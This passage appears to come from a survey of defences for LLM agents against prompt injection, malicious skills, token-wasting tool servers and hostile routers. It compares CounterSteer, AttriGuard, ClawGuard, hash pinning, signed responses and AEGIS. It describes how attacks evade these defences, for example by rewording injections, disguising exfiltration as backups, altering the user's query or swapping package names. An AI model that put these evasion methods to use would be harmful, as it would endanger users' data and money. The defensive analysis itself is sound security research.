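| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 36% / 80% | 7% / 87% | 13% / 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 53% / 88% | 5% / 81% | 3% / 84% |
| Nemotron 3 Super in OpenCode | 12% / 72% | 3% / 67% | 3% / 66% |

Warning the agent helped less. Adding 48 security rules to Sonnet 4.5's standing instructions reduced the attack success rate from 36% to 27%, and a warning that named the exact attack reduced it to 23%.

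Rewriting beforehand removed 82.4% of the injections. If the agent followed the remaining 17.6% as often as it had followed the originals, attacks would succeed in 0.176 × 36% = 6.3% of cases, close to the 7% measured for Sonnet 4.5. The remaining injections looked like normal procedure, such as an upload to a "backup" server. The guardian has no information about what the user wants, so it can't determine whether a backup belongs to the task. For the same reason, it would probably keep the needless but sensible-looking checks in a skill that wastes tokens.

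The rewriting also damaged legitimate documentation. The guardian deleted all 150 supporting documents and tried to move their contents into each skill's main file. The PowerPoint skills lost 58% of their text and the Word skills lost 52%. About half of the rewritten skills still referred to files that no longer existed.

Rewording the attacks made them harder to remove. Fujinuma and colleagues selected 43 cases in which new wordings had worked well on an unprotected agent. At least one wording succeeded in 81% of these cases without a guardian, in 40% with rewriting beforehand and in 19% with filtering on request. The search for new wordings ran without a guardian, so the test was not adaptive, and a publisher who searched against the guardian might do better.

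Scanners and guardians assume that the attacker is a publisher. They do not see the user's query or the replies of a remote server.

### Changing how the model reads tool replies

CounterSteer, the defence by Russinovich, does not try to recognise an attack. It changes the model's internal activity while the model reads a tool reply. To prepare it, the developer compares cases in which the model followed an injected instruction with cases in which it resisted. The average difference gives a direction *d* in the model's internal state *h*. In use, the defence subtracts a fixed amount of this direction at every token of a tool reply:

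*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ × (*h* − ασ*d*) / ‖*h* − ασ*d*‖

Here α sets the strength, σ is the usual spread of the internal states along *d*, and the scaling keeps the length of *h* unchanged. The edit applies to all tool text, so an attacker has no detector to fool. But only someone who runs the model can install the edit, so it does not help a developer who rents access to a closed model.

On five open models, the defence cut the rate of successful attacks on the AgentDojo tasks from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, while the models kept 93% to 100% of their normal usefulness. An adaptive attacker succeeded more often, though the defence still cut its success rate from 67% to 17.5% and from 73% to 18.8% on the two most thoroughly tested models.

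CounterSteer protects less well when the attacker changes only an argument in a call that the agent should make, such as the hotel's name in a booking. It held in 13 of 18 such cases. It also leaves the information in a reply intact, so a false price would still get through, and never edits the user's query.

### Safety judges and budget caps

Text that looks harmless may still lead to odd behaviour, so Zhou and colleagues tested three checks on whole runs of their token-wasting attack. In the first, they asked the model whether it should abort suspicious behaviour. In the other two, they gave the full record of the run to Qwen-Guard-3 or Llama-Guard-3, which are trained to recognise unsafe content.

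Each of the three defences flagged the attack in under 3% of runs, although they often flagged Overthink's decoy puzzle. The record contained nothing unsafe or off-topic, because the attack did its harm through quantity.

A cap on tokens or tool calls limits the loss from all three kinds of attacker, because it applies no matter who caused the extra work. But the attack still succeeded on most models under tight caps, using as much of the allowance as it could. For example, if an operator limited each run to 20,000 output tokens, the multiple for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench would fall from 315 to at most 77 (20,000/260), which is still a large increase for a simple lookup.

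A lower cap would stop more legitimate work. Token use in coding tasks commonly doubles between two runs of the same task, so the cap has to allow for that variation. An attack that adds 50% to 81%, like the skill with needless checks, fits within this margin. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each run with a baseline of normal behaviour. A call of 13,600 tokens would stand out in a hotel lookup even if the total were within budget. An attacker could respond with shorter lists and more calls, though each call would then add fewer tokens.

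### AttriGuard: testing what caused a call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call by running the model a second time with the same user request and earlier calls, but with weaker versions of the tool replies. Another model produces these versions by rewriting code-like structures as prose and direct commands as reports. For example, an order to send a passport number becomes a statement that the text contains a request for one.

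If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard allows the original call. If the second run doesn't call that function, AttriGuard blocks the original call, returns an empty result and reminds the agent of the user's task. If the second run calls the same function with different arguments, a language model checks whether the original call fits the user's request.

The idea is to measure how much the commanding force of the replies contributed to a call *c*:

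CE(*c*) = log P(*c* | *q*, replies) − log P(*c* | *q*, weakened replies)

A value near zero means the model would have made the call anyway. Commercial providers generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses whether the call reappears in the second run as a rough substitute. In the hotel example, a request for the terms of the €132 hotel should appear in both runs, while a call that sends the guest's passport number to an unrelated site should appear only in the first.

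The tests used 92 user tasks and 882 attack cases from AgentDojo. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three other defences for comparison. PromptArmor has a model delete injected instructions from tool text. MELON checks whether the agent makes the same call when the user's task is hidden. CaMeL plans the work before the agent reads any outside text. The adaptive attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases and could see how the defence reacted.

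| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | Not tested | 57.6% | 11 |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 29.5% | 54.3% | 21 |
| MELON | 0.3% | 82.0% | 54.3% | 17 |
| CaMeL | 0% | Not tested | 38.0% | 165 |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 67.4% | 32 |

On the static results alone, PromptArmor, MELON and AttriGuard appear almost equally good. AttriGuard's adaptive rate of 6.6% is based on four cases out of 61, so the true rate could be between about 3% and 16%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not change the measured rate. On Llama-3.3-70B, the adaptive rate was 9.8%.

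All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker replaced the commands with a mention that the site had more information. Opening a page is a plausible step in many tasks, so the call also appeared in the second run.

The adaptive tests also weakened the replies more than the tests of normal work did. With GPT-4.1-mini, this stronger setting reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.6% to 67.7%. At the weakest setting, the agent completed 76.5% of tasks, but 12% of attacks got through. When the agent worked only from the weakened replies, every attack in that test failed, but the agent completed only 61.8% of tasks, so AttriGuard uses those replies just for checking. On Llama-3.3-70B, the second run increased the agent's input from 22,770 to 45,419 tokens.

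AttriGuard assumes an attacker who controls text in tool replies, either as a server or as a publisher. It excludes harm that requires no tool call, such as a biased summary, and tasks in which the user has left the decision to the outside text. A false fact also passes the defence. If *r*₃ wrongly lists the €132 hotel as non-refundable, the weakened reply contains the same claim, and both runs move on to the €145 hotel. The token-wasting server would probably pass too, since every extra call serves the user's task.

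### ClawGuard: a policy that the user confirms

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a set of rules. The model drafts these rules from the user's request before the agent uses any tool. The rules list the sites the agent may contact, the files it may open and the commands it may run, and the user can correct them. The operator can add fixed prohibitions that always take priority, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. During the run, ClawGuard blocks forbidden calls, allows listed ones and asks the user about the rest. It also has a language model inspect every skill before its first use.

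For the hotel booking, the rules might let the agent send data only to the travel company's server. An instruction to send the passport number anywhere else would then fail, even if the model tried to follow it. The travel company could still ask for the number and receive it.

The researchers tested five models on OpenClaw. ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks prevented from 57% to 87% on Skill-Inject, from 62% to 90% on MCPTox and from 76% to 94% on MCP Security Bench. It made less difference to injections in web pages and documents, because the models already resisted at least 93% of those. The benchmarks use fixed attack texts, so the figures do not cover attackers who adapt their wording to ClawGuard.

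The agents kept 87.4% of their normal task completion when every approval request was refused. With up to three approvals per task, they kept 95.1%, and token use rose by 5%. Every approval request was also refused in the attack tests, so the security results come from the same condition as the 87.4% figure. Users who approve calls will finish more work, but some may also approve a malicious call.

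Several attacks still succeeded without making any forbidden call. One skill had the agent give high scores to websites about renewable energy, and another had it rewrite health documents to favour natural remedies. The rules limit what an agent may access but not how it judges what it reads, so they would not stop a false price either.

ClawGuard's protection also depends on the model that drafts its rules. On suspicious skills from a public marketplace, it raised the weakest model's rate of preventing data theft only from 41% to 67%. Zhao and colleagues explain that a weaker model inspects skills less accurately and writes less precise rules.

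### When the reference itself is false

AttriGuard and ClawGuard both use the user's request as the standard for judging calls. Suppose a browser extension changes the price limit in *q* from €150 to €250, which gives the rewritten query *q̃*. Both of AttriGuard's runs now contain *q̃*, so for a booking at €240

CE(*c*) = log P(*c* | *q̃*, replies) − log P(*c* | *q̃*, weakened replies) ≈ 0

and the booking goes through. AttriGuard has correctly established that the request caused the call, but the request is not the user's.

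ClawGuard would also derive its rules from the rewritten query *q̃*. The rules name sites, files and commands, so they would be the same whether the query said €150 or €250, and the user would have no reason to object. A cruder rewrite that sent the guest's details to a new site would add that site to the list of rules, where an attentive user might notice it. An extension that controls the page could hide that line too.

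Neither system claims to handle this case. The threat model of He and colleagues excludes attackers who can modify the user's input. Zhao and colleagues name altered instructions as a limitation and add that some OpenClaw installations accept connections from the public internet without enough protection, which could let an attacker alter the instructions.

A defence against rewriting needs a copy of the request from before the change. The user's device could sign the query as soon as the user submits it, and the agent's program could check the signature. This would expose a change made in transit, but not one an extension made before signing.

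Users can also check an action against their memory of the original request. If the agent asks the user, on a separate device, to confirm a €240 booking, the user can compare the price with the limit they remember. This works for prices, recipients and dates, but not for a rewrite that only adds tool calls, because the final booking is still correct.

### Fixing text with a hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. A client can detect any change to an approved tool description by storing its fingerprint and checking it before each use. If the description has changed, the client can stop and ask for new approval.

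A matching fingerprint proves that the description is the one the user approved. Pinning therefore defeats rug pulls, including mid-session changes, if the fingerprint also covers the argument list. An approved description can still be malicious, so pinning works best after a careful review.

A skill's fingerprint has to include every script and supporting file. It would then catch the skills whose scripts rewrote their other files between tasks. ClawGuard similarly keeps its verdict on a skill only while the content stays the same. But a script that downloads text from the attacker's machine keeps the same fingerprint whatever it downloads.

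The drawback is that users must repeatedly approve legitimate updates. Someone with 20 servers that each change a description once a month would get 240 approval requests a year, and would probably soon stop reading them.

### Safeguards on the user's side of a router

In their study of malicious routers, Liu and colleagues tested three safeguards that run on the user's machine: a policy gate, an anomaly screen and a response log. According to Xie and colleagues' summary of the study, an attacker can evade all three.

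A policy gate allows only approved commands or sites, but a router can keep the approved install command and site and change only the name of the software package to a similar one that the attacker controls. An anomaly screen looks for unusual responses, but a tampered call has a valid format and may look ordinary. A log can help investigators afterwards, although it contains only what the router delivered, so investigators cannot compare it with the original. None of the three can protect passwords or keys in the prompt, because the router has already read them by the time the response arrives.

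Defences that call a language model are also vulnerable if their requests go through the same hostile router, because the router can alter the model's answers. It could change the output of AttriGuard's second run or the rules that ClawGuard drafts, as it could change the answers of the automatic reviewers in coding agents.

### What a signed response proves

Some researchers have proposed that model providers sign their responses. A signature that covers both the request and the response would work like this:

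1. The provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The agent's program gets the public key from somewhere other than the router.
2. The provider receives a request *x*, produces a response *y* and computes the signature *s* = Sign(private key, hash(*x*, *y*)).
3. The router passes *y* and *s* to the agent's program.
4. The program computes the hash from the request it sent and the response it received, and checks it against *s* with the public key.

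If the router has replaced a tool call in *y* or changed the user's query in *x*, the hashes differ and the check fails. A fresh random number in each request also prevents the router from reusing an old signed response.

Xie and colleagues point out several limits of response signing. Providers have to take part, and the proposals they compare cover only the response, so a router could still change the query. A coding agent may also act on the first part of a streamed response before the signature over the whole response arrives. Signing also doesn't keep the prompt secret.

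A tool server could sign its replies in the same way, but a correctly signed reply can still be false. If the travel company wrongly lists the €132 hotel as non-refundable, the signature check still succeeds, because it uses only the public key, the text and the signature.

The signature does give the user evidence that the company made the claim, which may matter in a dispute. A stronger arrangement would be for the hotel to sign and date its own terms. The travel company could then not change them without being detected, though it could still leave the hotel out of the list.

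### AEGIS: a router that can prove which program it runs

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read or change the traffic. The part that handles the text runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. Accounts and billing stay outside. The user's program checks the enclave through a process called attestation:

1. The operator publishes the source code. The user, or someone the user trusts, reads it, builds the program and records its measurement, which is a hash of the finished program.
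2. At the start of a session, the user's program sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The hardware returns a signed document with the measurement of the program that is running, the random number and a fingerprint of the enclave's connection certificate.
4. The user's program checks the signature and compares all three values. Only then does it send the prompt.

The signature shows that the document comes from genuine hardware, and the measurement shows that the enclave is running the published program. The random number shows that the document is new, and the certificate shows that the user's connection ends inside this enclave. Attestation therefore proves which program is running, but users still depend on the review in the first step to know whether that program is trustworthy.

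Xie and colleagues kept the relay to 851 lines of code to make this review manageable. They planted ten faults in a test version. Codex found eight of them, and Claude Code found all ten. A programmer who wanted to hide a flaw might do so more carefully than the researchers did.

Four attacks worked on an ordinary router: replacing a tool call, swapping a software package, attacking only under certain conditions, and searching the traffic for secrets. AEGIS blocked all four, and also withstood attempts to misuse the connection between the enclave and the outside machine. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, 2 from the protection and the rest from relaying, and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request.

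The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may let an observer reconstruct part of a response. AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a router and reads the text unencrypted, so on that path the guarantee ends at OpenRouter. AEGIS relays exactly what the agent sends, so false information from the travel company's server reaches the model unchanged.

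### Coverage by channel

The table combines test results with inferences from each defence's design. "No" means that the defence does not check that channel. AttriGuard, ClawGuard and CounterSteer treat text in a reply the same way whether the server or a third party wrote it, but most of their tests used attack texts written in advance.

| Defence | Rewritten query | Reply chosen or altered during the run | Fixed published text |
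|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Missed the decoy puzzle | Missed the token-wasting server | Untested |
| χmera detector | Known attacks only | Untested | Untested |
| Skill scanning and rewriting | No | No | Most malicious skills, fewer after rewording |
| CounterSteer | No | Most injected instructions, not false facts | Most injected instructions, not false facts |
| Self-monitoring and safety judges | Often flagged the decoy puzzle | Under 3% of token-wasting runs | Untested |
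| Token and call caps | Limit the cost | Limit the cost | Limit the cost |
| AttriGuard | No | Injected calls, not false facts | Injected calls, not false facts |
| ClawGuard | Only if the user notices an odd rule | Forbidden calls, not false facts | Forbidden calls, not biased judgements |
| Hash of a description or skill | No | Changed descriptions, not replies | Changes after approval |
| Signed provider responses | Changes by a router, if the signature covers the request | Changes by a router | No |
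| AEGIS | Changes by the router's operator | Changes by the router's operator | No |
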